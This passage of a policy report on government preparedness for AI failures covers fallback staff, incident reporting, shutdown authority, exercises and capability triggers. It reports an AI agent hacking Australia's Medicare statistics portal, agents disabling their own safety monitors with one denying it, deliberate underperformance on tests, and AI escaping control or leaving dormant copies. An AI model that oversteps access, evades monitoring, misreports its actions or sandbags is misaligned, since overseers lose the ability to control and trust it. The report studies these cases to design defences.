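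| Compensation | People recover money they lost through a wrong decision | Payments, and staff to find those affected |

The 100 officers can't fully replace the AI, so during a stoppage the queue would grow by 8,000 claims a week and reach 32,000 after four weeks. If the agency paid £100 at the end of each week to everyone still waiting, it would make 80,000 payments costing £8 million. Most of that money would go to people who qualified. The 30% who did not qualify would receive £2.4 million, and recovering it from disabled people with little money would probably be slow and cruel.

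Keeping all 500 officers would avoid the queue but cost £25 million a year, which would remove much of the reason to use AI. The smaller reserve costs £50 million over ten years, or half a percent of the ministry's £10 billion fund. Reserves for a hundred such agencies would take half the fund, so the ministry has to decide which services people can't do without for a month.

Societies already use separation and backups to protect against older dangers. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a power grid. With AI, the agency must also keep a working copy of the previous model. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and retires it when the successor arrives, the agency has nothing to go back to. The agency should settle access to the previous model in the contract, before it depends on the system.

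Income insurance pays people who lose their wages, whatever the cause, so nobody has to predict which jobs AI will replace or prove afterwards that it replaced them. Suppose the insurance pays 60% of a £30,000 salary, and in an ordinary year 1% of workers claim for an average of six months. It then costs 0.01 × £9,000 = £90 per worker. If AI displaced 10% of workers in one year, the cost would rise to £900. In a country with 30 million workers, premiums set for an ordinary year would bring in £2.7 billion, while claims would come to £27 billion. The ministry's whole fund would cover less than half of the gap, so the insurance could cover sudden mass unemployment only if the government could borrow.

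Compensation has a different weakness, because someone has to establish who suffered a loss. The agency can do this fairly easily by reopening every claim the successor refused. It is much harder when AI is only one of several causes. Bernardi and colleagues say that AI's role in many harms is indirect and diffuse, which makes it harder to trace than smoking's role in disease. They also note that compensation can leave people financially better off than before the harm, for example when a payment exceeds their lost wages. But a family that has lost its home may not be able to get it back with back pay a year later.

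### The Medicare breach of June 2026

All these measures help sooner if the people in charge learn quickly that something has gone wrong. In 2026 the Australian government learned about a breach of its health service almost three months late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at first that the government didn't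 believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Stage of the delay | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 9 days |

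OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw four days after that.

A different remedy would shorten each stage. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of recording the breach, the government would have learned of it at least 26 days sooner. That rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed it. OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of agent runs. To shorten the last stage, the government needs a contact point with somebody on duty, and officials who know whom to tell next.

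The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reached similar conclusions in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own arrangements, which agencies had designed and tested for malicious attacks. Officials weren't sure how new this incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond computer security. The department recommended considering mandatory AI safety reports with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as hacking.

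Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose large penalties on companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations, including one to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. The head of the Australian Computer Society reasonably asked where the government would find the skilled people to investigate such incidents, since a report within three days helps only if someone can assess it.

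The breach did prompt quick action elsewhere. Before the end of September, the government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

### When an agent switches off the alarm

Companies can only report behaviour they have noticed, so reporting depends on monitoring. In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off alerts to the security team during a repair because of an earlier instruction about not sending messages. Another removed a monitor while moving a program and then denied doing so. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea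 Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence. Planners can learn from the cases without knowing the cause. If an alarm rings only when it detects trouble, its silence doesn't show whether it is still connected. The agency's monitor should therefore send a signal every few minutes to a computer that the AI can't reach, and a person should investigate when the signal stops. The AI should also have no permission to change the monitor, however reasonable its request sounds. This will annoy engineers, who will sometimes have to make changes by hand that an agent could have made in seconds.

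### Who may order a shutdown

Several organisations can each stop a different part of an AI system. An agency using the system can disconnect its own copy, the developer can withdraw the model from every customer, and the company that owns the computers can cut off the hardware. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the last two powers and suggests that developers arrange help from outside experts before an emergency.

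These organisations' plans can conflict. Suppose the developer plans to withdraw a faulty model within an hour, while the agency's plan assumes two days to call in its officers. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave claimants with nobody to decide their cases. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public register to catch such conflicts. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of emergencies, stating what they would do and with what resources. The authority in charge would look for gaps and overlaps, and companies could lose a bond if they failed to act as promised.

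Mengesha expects resistance to this idea. A company that invests in standby capacity pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, and a vague plan leaves it freer to bargain later. A register could also fill up with untested plans. Even so, a register would be better than first discussing plans during an emergency, as governments have often done. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites work by Chatham House showing that the networks which responded to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 formed during those events. The paper recommends naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, which costs very little.

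#### Making it affordable to stop

The person with authority to stop the system will usually have to decide before knowing whether it is faulty. Fallback capacity also makes it reasonable to stop on much weaker evidence. Suppose the agency's director estimates that a fault would do £1 million of harm a week. With no fallback, stopping for a week would cause £800,000 worth of hardship and disruption, so the director should stop only if the probability of a fault is above 80%. With 100 practised officers and provisional payments, the main cost of stopping in the first week is £240,000 in overpayments, so stopping is worthwhile if the probability is above 24%.

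Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this argument for far larger emergencies. A government might have to shut down networks or power supplies to contain an AI system that nobody controlled. It is more likely to do so if it has secured food and medicine well enough for people to survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations are politically easier than slowing AI development, and a government can begin them at once.

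He recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. When the loss is accidental, as when automated trading systems react to each other in a spiral, an automatic circuit-breaker can halt them, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so officials have to escalate step by step, from isolating it to cutting off its computers and, in the worst case, the power. They also have to remove the threat before restoring service, because the system may have left dormant copies elsewhere.

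It may be hard to tell which kind of incident is happening. OpenAI studied its agents for at least two weeks and still could not say whether they had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. For the first few hours, officials therefore need steps that make sense in both cases, such as withdrawing the system's permissions and copying the evidence to a place the system can't reach.

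#### Keeping payments going and finding the cause

Once the agency has stopped the successor, the separate payment system keeps paying existing claimants. Officers handle the most urgent new claims first, and other new claimants receive provisional payments. If the previous model still works, the agency can bring it back within days, after checking its decisions on recent claims.

Meanwhile, investigators look for patterns in the claims on which officers and the AI disagreed. If many involve missing records, investigators can add the records to a copy of one claim and run it again. If the AI then approves a claim it had refused, that is evidence that the missing records caused the refusal. Investigators need to repeat this test many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same case. They also shouldn't rely on the model's account of its reasons.

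Investigations also depend on people's accounts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends blameless investigations, on the grounds that those closest to an incident will speak more honestly if they don't expect punishment. That is hard to reconcile with Australia's plans for penalties and possible criminal charges. Fear of prosecution gives engineers a reason to say nothing, but without penalties, companies may skip expensive precautions. One compromise is to protect individuals who report mistakes promptly and penalise companies that hide or delay reports. This wouldn't satisfy people who think a company should pay for the harm even when it reports on time, though requiring compensation could partly meet their objection.

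### Evidence from exercises

Organisations can rehearse much of this. The most common method is the tabletop exercise, in which small groups talk through an emergency under time pressure. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes it as much simpler to run than a technical exercise on a simulated network, and more relevant to managers. Taking 30 people away from their work for a day would cost the agency about £7,000 in salaries.

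More elaborate exercises test whether managers and engineers can work together. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) describes one that lasts about seven hours. A technical team investigates a simulated attack while a strategic team decides what the organisation should do, and the two exchange information. In organisations new to crisis management, the strategic team can have difficulty telling the technical team clearly which computer services are most important to keep running. At the disability agency, engineers might spend the first day restoring the claims website when the director mainly wanted existing claimants to be paid on Friday.

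*AgentBnB* (2025) lists recurring weaknesses in exercises, including predictable scripts, participants who have to play several roles at once, and too little attention to how legal, executive and technical teams depend on each other. Organisations also rarely record the lessons in a form that anyone uses later, so the third step of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle fails. Predictable scripts are the most serious weakness when preparing for unforeseen behaviour, because people who know what is coming only practise following instructions. A better exercise would keep the fault secret from everyone except the organisers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies could give governments the loss scenarios from their own safety analyses, which would provide fresh material for exercises.

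*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have held emergency exercises involving AI since 2024, which is easier to check than how good the exercises were. A country could meet that standard with one afternoon's discussion. The ministry would learn more by sending an unannounced message to the agency's reporting address on a Friday night and timing how long it took to reach someone with authority to act. In the Medicare case, the government learned how long this took during a real incident.

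### When every agency uses the same model

Fallback plans usually assume that only a few things fail at once. Suppose ten agencies each have a 5% chance of losing their AI system in a given month, and they share a reserve of trained staff large enough to cover two of them. If the failures are independent, three or more systems fail, exceeding the reserve, in about 1.2% of months. If all ten agencies use the same model and their systems fail together, the reserve is too small in 5% of months, when it covers only a fifth of what they need. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so an official who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

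Buying from several suppliers reduces this danger but costs more, because each system needs its own contract, testing and trained staff. It may also protect less than it seems, because two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, or a developer may have trained one model on the other's output, which can pass on faults. The agency should ask what its backup system is built on, and test both systems on the same unusual claims to see whether they make the same mistakes.

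Bernardi and colleagues expect institutions to rely on AI auditors as AI produces more work than people can supervise. But an auditor built on the same model as the agency's system might make the same mistake and approve all 200 wrong refusals.

### Harm too gradual to notice

A weekly sample can reveal a sudden fault but may miss a slow one. If the agency's refusal rate starts at 30% and rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, each month's change is about as large as ordinary chance variation, but after three years the rate is about 41%. Officers may not object, because they have grown used to the AI's standards and apply them too. One protection is to keep a sealed set of claims that people decided before the AI arrived, and to have both the officers and the AI decide them again every year.

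Bernardi and colleagues describe a larger-scale version of this process, which they call loss of control to AI decision-makers. It can happen without bad intentions. One institution adopts AI for some decision because it seems cheaper or better than people, and others follow to keep up. In time AI might replace company directors, government policy-makers and military commanders. The initial harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and people can no longer oversee them effectively. The impact might be some very bad decisions, people losing the skill to decide for themselves or, if the AI's aims conflict with human ones, permanent loss of control.

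At the disability agency, this could happen because stopping the AI would do more harm each year. When the AI arrived, 400 experienced officers left, and the agency could have called them back in an emergency. If 15% of those still available become unavailable each year, about 177 could return after five years and 79 after ten. Other services also come to depend on the agency's instant decisions. The director therefore needs stronger evidence each year to justify stopping the system. Once stopping would do more harm than the fault, the director will leave the AI running even when certain that it is faulty, and the agency will have lost control without anyone deciding to give it up.

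Gruetzemacher includes this kind of overdependence among accidental losses of control, which he would handle with circuit-breakers. Circuit-breakers seem poorly suited to this problem because no sudden event would trigger one, and by the time anyone wants to use one, the country may be unable to cope with the effects. He also leaves detection, the hardest part of a gradual case, outside his framework.

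Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures at each point in the chain. A government could keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions until trials show it is trustworthy, as regulators do with new medicines. It could require human oversight of others and protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, a public body could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Australia has started on the first two, with a planned framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies.

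The argument against such limits is that they also harm people. If officers get 8% of claims wrong and the AI gets 5% wrong, keeping people in charge of 10,000 claims a week means 300 more mistakes. An agency that accepts this argument can let the AI decide and still keep the ability to stop it. For example, it could work without AI for one day every three months and measure how many claims its staff could handle. If the number fell each time, the agency would find out while it could still hire and train people. Service would be slower on those four days a year.

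### Damage that nobody can repair

Some harms can't be remedied. If someone dies because a wrong refusal left them unable to buy medicine, back pay can go to their relatives but can't undo the death. The disasters in the ministry's irreversible future are also beyond remedy, on a larger scale. Other damage becomes permanent because of what follows it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a disruption to jobs severe enough to destabilise a society, where the instability would be harder to put right than the early job losses.

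A government agency has to act against irreversible harms before they first occur. It can do some of this without predicting how an AI system will fail, by granting the system permissions according to whether people could undo the result. For example, the system might be allowed to delay a payment by a day but not to erase a medical record or permanently end someone's claim. The agency will need staff on duty at night for the actions it reserves to people.

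But a permission only limits a system that can't get around it. Nobody had given OpenAI's agent permission to enter the Medicare portal. For an AI system that can break into other systems by itself, the ministry has to rely on external barriers it can't get past, or on developers not building or running it.

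## Setting triggers and revising rules

Many of the ministry's measures will stop working at some point. A hospital can test each new version of its AI system for eight weeks before installing it, but only while new versions arrive more than eight weeks apart. The ministry can decide now what it will do when that changes, and which observation will serve as the trigger for an action or a review. Dutch water planners have worked this way for more than a decade, and their record shows how to do it and where it goes wrong.

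### Finding where each measure stops working

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a planning method that starts by identifying the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet its target. Those conditions are the measure's tipping point, and the date they arrive is its "sell-by date". A dike high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at half a metre, whether that happens in 2060 or 2110, so planners who disagree about the date can still agree on the condition.

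The planners then list what could replace each measure and draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where the country can change to another line. Every route meets the minimum standard, so people can choose between them by cost and side effects. Finally, the planners monitor the conditions that bring each tipping point closer and set triggers early enough for the next measure to be ready.

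Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. The aim was to limit water shortages to no more than one every ten years. They assumed that the sea could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and that the population, then 16 million, could fall to 12 million or grow to 24 million. These are some of their rough estimates.

| Measure | Sell-by date |
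|---|---|
| Improve the present plan with flexible water levels | 2030–2040 |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m, using existing structures | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m and adapt the structures | After 2100 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 |

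They considered it illogical to begin with a large measure, because the large measures could wait and might prove unnecessary. But raising the lake can wait only if nobody builds houses where the water would go, so the government needs planning rules now for something it may not do before 2080. Some choices also rule out others. If the country installs huge pumps to deal with flooding and keeps the lake at its present level, it can no longer store more water by raising the lake.

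Haasnoot and colleagues first expected the current plan to last about 30 years, but newer model results suggested about 50 for the same target. By the newer estimate, a plan that scheduled the next measure for a fixed year would have introduced it about 20 years too early, while a trigger tied to water demand would have shifted as the evidence changed.

### What happened in the Netherlands

The Dutch government built this thinking into its national Delta Programme. The programme's *The approach* describes a yearly report to parliament, a full review every six years, and a Signal Group of experts from bodies such as the weather institute and the statistics office. According to the programme's *Signal Group*, the group looks for changes in technology and public attitudes as well as in the water. The group's warning that the sea might rise faster led the responsible minister to start a research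 programme in 2019.

The second six-yearly review appeared in September 2026. The official in charge, Co Verdaas, told the government that it could not carry on as before and that spending had to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2% (DutchNews, 2026). Reviews are meant to give governments such costly and unwelcome advice, but they do not guarantee that the government will fund it.

The programme has been much worse at finishing its measures on time. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined its freshwater projects. Almost three-quarters of the measures it examined from the 2015–2021 phase ran late, and the 15 in the main water system were three years late on average. Spending reached €513 million against a budget of €365 million. New rules for the level of the IJsselmeer came five years late. Even a project to measure the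 flow in one stretch of river was four years late, and without measurements planners can't tell when a trigger has been reached. These were supposed to be the easy measures. But projects often ran on schedule when the minister shared the cost and brought in local authorities early.

Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers and found that few countries or cities had fully carried out a pathways plan. Planning law mostly assumes fixed plans, politicians dislike leaving developers unsure what they may build, and developers want their profits before the next election. Only 18 of the papers named indicators to monitor, and 13 set values that would trigger action. The review also cites American water agencies whose adaptive plans failed in court because they didn't specify how the agencies would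 meet their legal duties.

### A pathway for the disability agency

The method isn't worth the trouble when there is little uncertainty or only one option, but the ministry's disability agency has plenty of both. Suppose its supplier now releases a new AI system every 16 weeks, and the gap halves each year. (These figures are invented too.)

| Measure | Stops working when | Time needed to prepare |
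|---|---|---|
| Test every version for eight weeks | Versions arrive less than eight weeks apart | Already in place |
| Double the testing team and finish in four weeks | Versions arrive less than four weeks apart | Six months |
| Keep one tested version and skip the rest | The supplier withdraws it, or attackers learn to exploit it | A contract clause, before signing |
| Return all decisions to people | The agency can no longer recruit or pay enough officers | Two years |

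At this rate the present tests will stop working in a year. Hiring takes six months, so the agency should start when the gap between versions falls to about 11 weeks. The larger team gives the agency one more year. After that it has to keep an old version or go back to using people. Going back takes two years to prepare, so the agency should start recruiting officers today unless its contract lets it keep an old version. A clause allowing that costs little and matters more than anything else in the table, which is easy to miss when each measure is judged alone.

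### The arithmetic of a trigger

Lead time is the time a measure needs between the decision to take it and its taking effect. An indicator that grows steadily by doubling will keep doubling during the lead time, so the trigger has to sit well below the level that is dangerous:

*trigger = danger level × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time)*

If the indicator doubles every four months and the response takes twelve months to prepare, the indicator will double three times before the response is ready. The trigger should therefore be set at one-eighth of the danger level. If AI-assisted research halves the doubling time to two months, the indicator will double six times, and the trigger should be set at one sixty-fourth of the danger level.

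| Doubling time | Lead time of 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 71% of the danger level | 35% | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 months | 25% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

If a ministry set its trigger at one-eighth of the danger level and the doubling time then fell to two months, the measured quantity would reach the danger level six months after passing the trigger, with half the ministry's work still to do.

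Lead time also includes every delay before the work starts. If testers test only every three months and ministers need six months to approve the money, a twelve-month response can take 21 months, and the trigger drops from one-eighth to about one thirty-eighth. If developers use their best models internally for four months before releasing them, public models have only half the true level of capability, and the trigger has to halve again.

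In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. If that level is 160 hours of professional work, and the ministry wants its 24-month hospital programme finished by then, the trigger depends on how quickly AI improves. With the seven-month doubling time that METR measured, the trigger is about 15 hours, which AI would reach around November 2026, starting from nearly five hours in December 2025. If the doubling time is really four months, the trigger is two and a half hours, and the ministry had already missed it by December 2025. Two officials who agree about the danger and the lead time could still disagree about whether the programme is late, because they infer different doubling times from the same few data points.

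If a trigger is below today's level, it has already been reached, so the ministry has to start its response at once, find a faster one, or ask for AI development to slow down.

Low triggers also cause false alarms, since the indicator may stop growing long before it reaches the danger level. Splitting the response into stages can limit the money wasted on them. The hospital programme might begin with six months of cheap design work, followed by 18 months of expensive installation. If the indicator doubles every four months, design starts when it reaches one sixty-fourth of the danger level, and installation starts at about one twenty-third. The indicator nearly triples between those two points, which gives officials somewhat better evidence that the trend is real before they spend most of the money.

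Shortening the lead time helps even more. With a two-month doubling time, cutting the response from twelve months to six raises the trigger from one sixty-fourth to one-eighth. If the ministry has contracts signed, designs finished and engineers trained in advance, it can therefore wait for better evidence. Deltaprogramma (2026), the Dutch plan for 2027, follows the same reasoning in reserving land along the large waters for dikes that do not need to be built yet.

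#### Choosing something measurable

Haasnoot and colleagues warn that some signals are hard to detect in time. Extreme river flows vary so much from year to year that a real change can go undetected for decades, while sea level and land use change gradually. Serious AI-enabled attacks are more like extreme flows. A country that averages two a year will suffer four or more in about one year in seven by chance alone. The cost of running a model of given ability and the length of task that models can finish change more gradually, as sea level does, so they are better triggers, though they are further removed from the harm the ministry cares about.

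### Capability for security, effects for the economy

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use different evidence for different policies. Governments should base security measures on demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. This means testing models before release, which requires access to them. Officials also have to judge whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders. Governments can base economic measures on observed effects, such as job losses, falling wages or rising productivity. Support for research and training should continue steadily, since stopping and starting it with each new forecast wastes money.

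This division is sensible, but following it literally would start some security measures too late. The hospitals' 24-month programme, for example, has to begin well before any model can break into their networks. The ministry therefore has to set the trigger at a lesser ability that models would reach first, and accept weaker evidence.

Governments cannot delay economic policy indefinitely either. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that move with the worker take years of legislation and administration to set up. The ministry's income insurance therefore has to be ready before the job losses begin.

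### Review first, or act automatically

Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reassessing plans, but they warn against "trip wires" that set off a strategic response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, beaten tests designed to last for years and reached consumers very quickly, yet none of these milestones alone changed policy much. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

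Others want such if-then commitments, which are promises that a stated safeguard will be in place if AI reaches a stated capability. AI companies' safety frameworks already contain some. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes them for public bodies but has not tested the proposal. Certain capabilities or incidents would automatically trigger stricter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. Xavier argues that governments will always lack full evidence, so they should decide how to respond before they are under pressure.

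Governments' failure to respond to past AI milestones is weaker evidence against if-then commitments than it seems. Nobody had promised to act when AI passed a bar examination, and passing one turned out not to be dangerous, so governments may have been right not to respond. The milestones do suggest that an impressive result alone won't make a government act, but that could equally be a reason to commit in advance.

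The faster an indicator grows, the stronger the case for acting automatically. If it doubles every four months, it grows nearly threefold during six months of deliberation, so a government that insists on deliberating must set its trigger at just over a third of the level used by one that has already decided what to do. The lower trigger will cause more false alarms, which will make deliberation look wiser than it was. Automatic action is worse when the response is drastic. A badly worded threshold could shut down the disability agency's system merely because a test changed, and after one such mistake ministers would probably abolish the trigger.

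The ministry could make the early, reversible steps automatic and leave the drastic ones to people. When the hacking indicator reached its trigger, money for design work would become available without a vote, and testers would get access to the hospitals' systems. Installation would go ahead after 30 days unless the minister published reasons to stop it. The named official would still decide whether to shut down a national service, but would have to do so within a day. Governments usually miss a trigger through inaction, and these rules would make inaction visible while leaving room for judgement.

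Plans also need triggers for relaxing controls. Sarma and colleagues note that the losses from excessive caution are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations people never pursued. If the indicator has not grown for 18 months, for example, the extra controls could lapse unless officials justify them again.

### Four legal devices

A trigger in a planning document is not legally binding. Legislators can make it binding in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

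| Device | If nobody acts | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | The rule stays as it is | Lasting safeguards | Officials write a report and change nothing |
| Expiry clause | The rule disappears | Emergency powers | A needed protection lapses in a deadlock |
| Delegated power | The rule stays until a minister or agency changes it | Technical details that date quickly | Less scrutiny, and a single target for lobbyists |
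| Updatable threshold | The old number still applies | Limits on computing power or test scores | The number no longer tracks the danger |

Expiry clauses appeal to anyone who distrusts government, and they are probably appropriate for powers such as closing down networks. They are a poor choice for protections against irreversible harm, because companies that dislike a rule can then end it just by delaying its renewal.

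The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the subject changes. Six years is reasonable for sea level, but an AI indicator that doubles every four months would grow more than 260,000-fold in six years and eightfold in one, which is why Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments could be too slow. Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months, during which the same indicator would grow 1.7-fold or 2.8-fold. Parliaments can't rewrite statutes that often, so they would have to delegate some of the revisions.

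### The EU, the United States and the Accord

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses several of these devices. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. This power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object. The Commission must also consider every year whether to revise the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

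The threshold needs this flexibility. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model at the threshold could be matched two years later with a ninth of the computation. The new model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside the presumption. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed it.

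The dates in the Act were less flexible. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed for guidance on compliance were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which required new legislation. Under the original proposal, the duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices would have until August 2028.

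That is a trigger with a final date attached. The final date is a good idea because without it a standards committee could postpone the law indefinitely. But the trigger depends on when the standards are ready, regardless of how dangerous the systems have become. Sixteen months is four doublings at the pace used above. The Commission had a fair reason, because small firms can't follow rules that nobody has explained. But it could have planned for late standards from the start by setting simpler duties to apply in the meantime.

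American policy in 2026 moved much faster and with fewer rules. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts both interventions and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

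No legislature could have acted so quickly, and 19 days is a short interruption if the danger was real. But outsiders can't judge whether it was. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). There may be good reasons to keep test questions secret, but they don't apply to who decides, on what grounds, by when, and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, developers can't prepare for a trigger and the public can't tell whether officials ignored one. The 30 days are also short for anyone else who has to respond, since they would cover only one of the hospitals' 24 months.

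The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, relies on fixed deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are easier to check than most AI commitments. The order is odd, though, because companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. That could work if the auditors help find gaps in the draft standards, but it could also let companies pick firms whose methods suit them and then press for standards that match. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

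None of the three cases ties a defensive programme, such as the hospitals', to a measured capability. The EU threshold determines which developers have extra duties, the American framework leaves the decision to officials, and the Accord relies on scheduled dates. Proposals for agreed limits on AI capability would come closer, but they cover what developers may build, not defensive programmes.

### How triggers fail

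People game indicators once something depends on them. Sarma and colleagues describe FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics that OpenAI funded. The company had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Sarma and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from a well-known exam set 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. In those cases the temptation was to inflate scores, but once a high score triggers restrictions, developers will be tempted to score low. They may find it easy to fail a test on purpose even if its scores are hard to inflate.

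Companies can also change a product to avoid a rule. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that firms will split up or relabel systems to stay out of a high-risk category, so that compliance improves while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz offers no new data, and avoidance alone is not a reason to forgo regulation, since governments still collect taxes even though people avoid them. It is a good reason to watch for harm outside the regulated category. If the disability agency's supplier renamed its system a "drafting assistant" because rules covered only systems that decide claims, the agency should still count how often officers overturn the drafts.

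A trigger is harder to game when it relies on several indicators. Suppose each of three tests raises a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a trigger that requires two of the three would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and miss about 10% of real dangers. Three tests run by the same developer wouldn't have independent errors, so at least one test should use questions the developer has never seen and be run by people it doesn't pay.

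A trigger can also work as designed and change nothing. The Dutch reviews were public, regular and expert, but the projects were still late. The remedy is for the ministry to set aside money before the trigger is reached, name a responsible official, and report to parliament when the deadline passes. The audit office's finding about shared funding suggests that setting aside the money matters most.

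Regulatory capture is harder to see from outside. The companies that know most about AI capabilities also have the most to gain from where the threshold is set, and a small regulator may depend on them for data, staff and computing power. The Dutch separate the experts who report a change from the officials who decide what to do about it. The ministry could copy this and publish the experts' advice before ministers respond. Ministers could still give in to lobbyists, but the advice would already be public.

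A government trying to keep its rules current may revise them too often. If hospitals need nine months to comply with a rule and the rule changes every six, no hospital will comply with the current version. Large developers can afford lawyers to keep up with the changes, while small ones leave the market or stop trying to comply. Postponing deadlines does similar damage. If the EU's August 2026 date moved, a company that had hired staff to meet it would have been better off waiting, and it would wait next time.

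The ministry could keep the duties stable and change only the numerical triggers, on two fixed dates a year with several months' notice. Emergency changes could take effect at once but lapse after 90 days unless the regulator confirms them. The rules would sometimes be half a year out of date, which the ministry can allow for by setting the triggers lower.

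## Plans for a superintelligence that builds further AGI

Most of the ministry's measures rely on people who can examine an AI system, notice that it has gone wrong and stop it. Suppose the hospitals' supplier now has a superintelligence that designs new AGI systems every few weeks for hospitals, power companies and laboratories. Inspectors can't follow its reasoning, and each system is out of date by the time they finish testing it.

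People who have thought about this disagree about what to do. Some would never build the superintelligence. Others would approach it slowly and check each step, let trustworthy AI supervise its own successors, or strengthen society without drastic controls. Each plan depends on an assumption about the successors or the people who might build them, and the ministry needs to know what it would have left if that assumption proved false.

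### What can be left to a superintelligence

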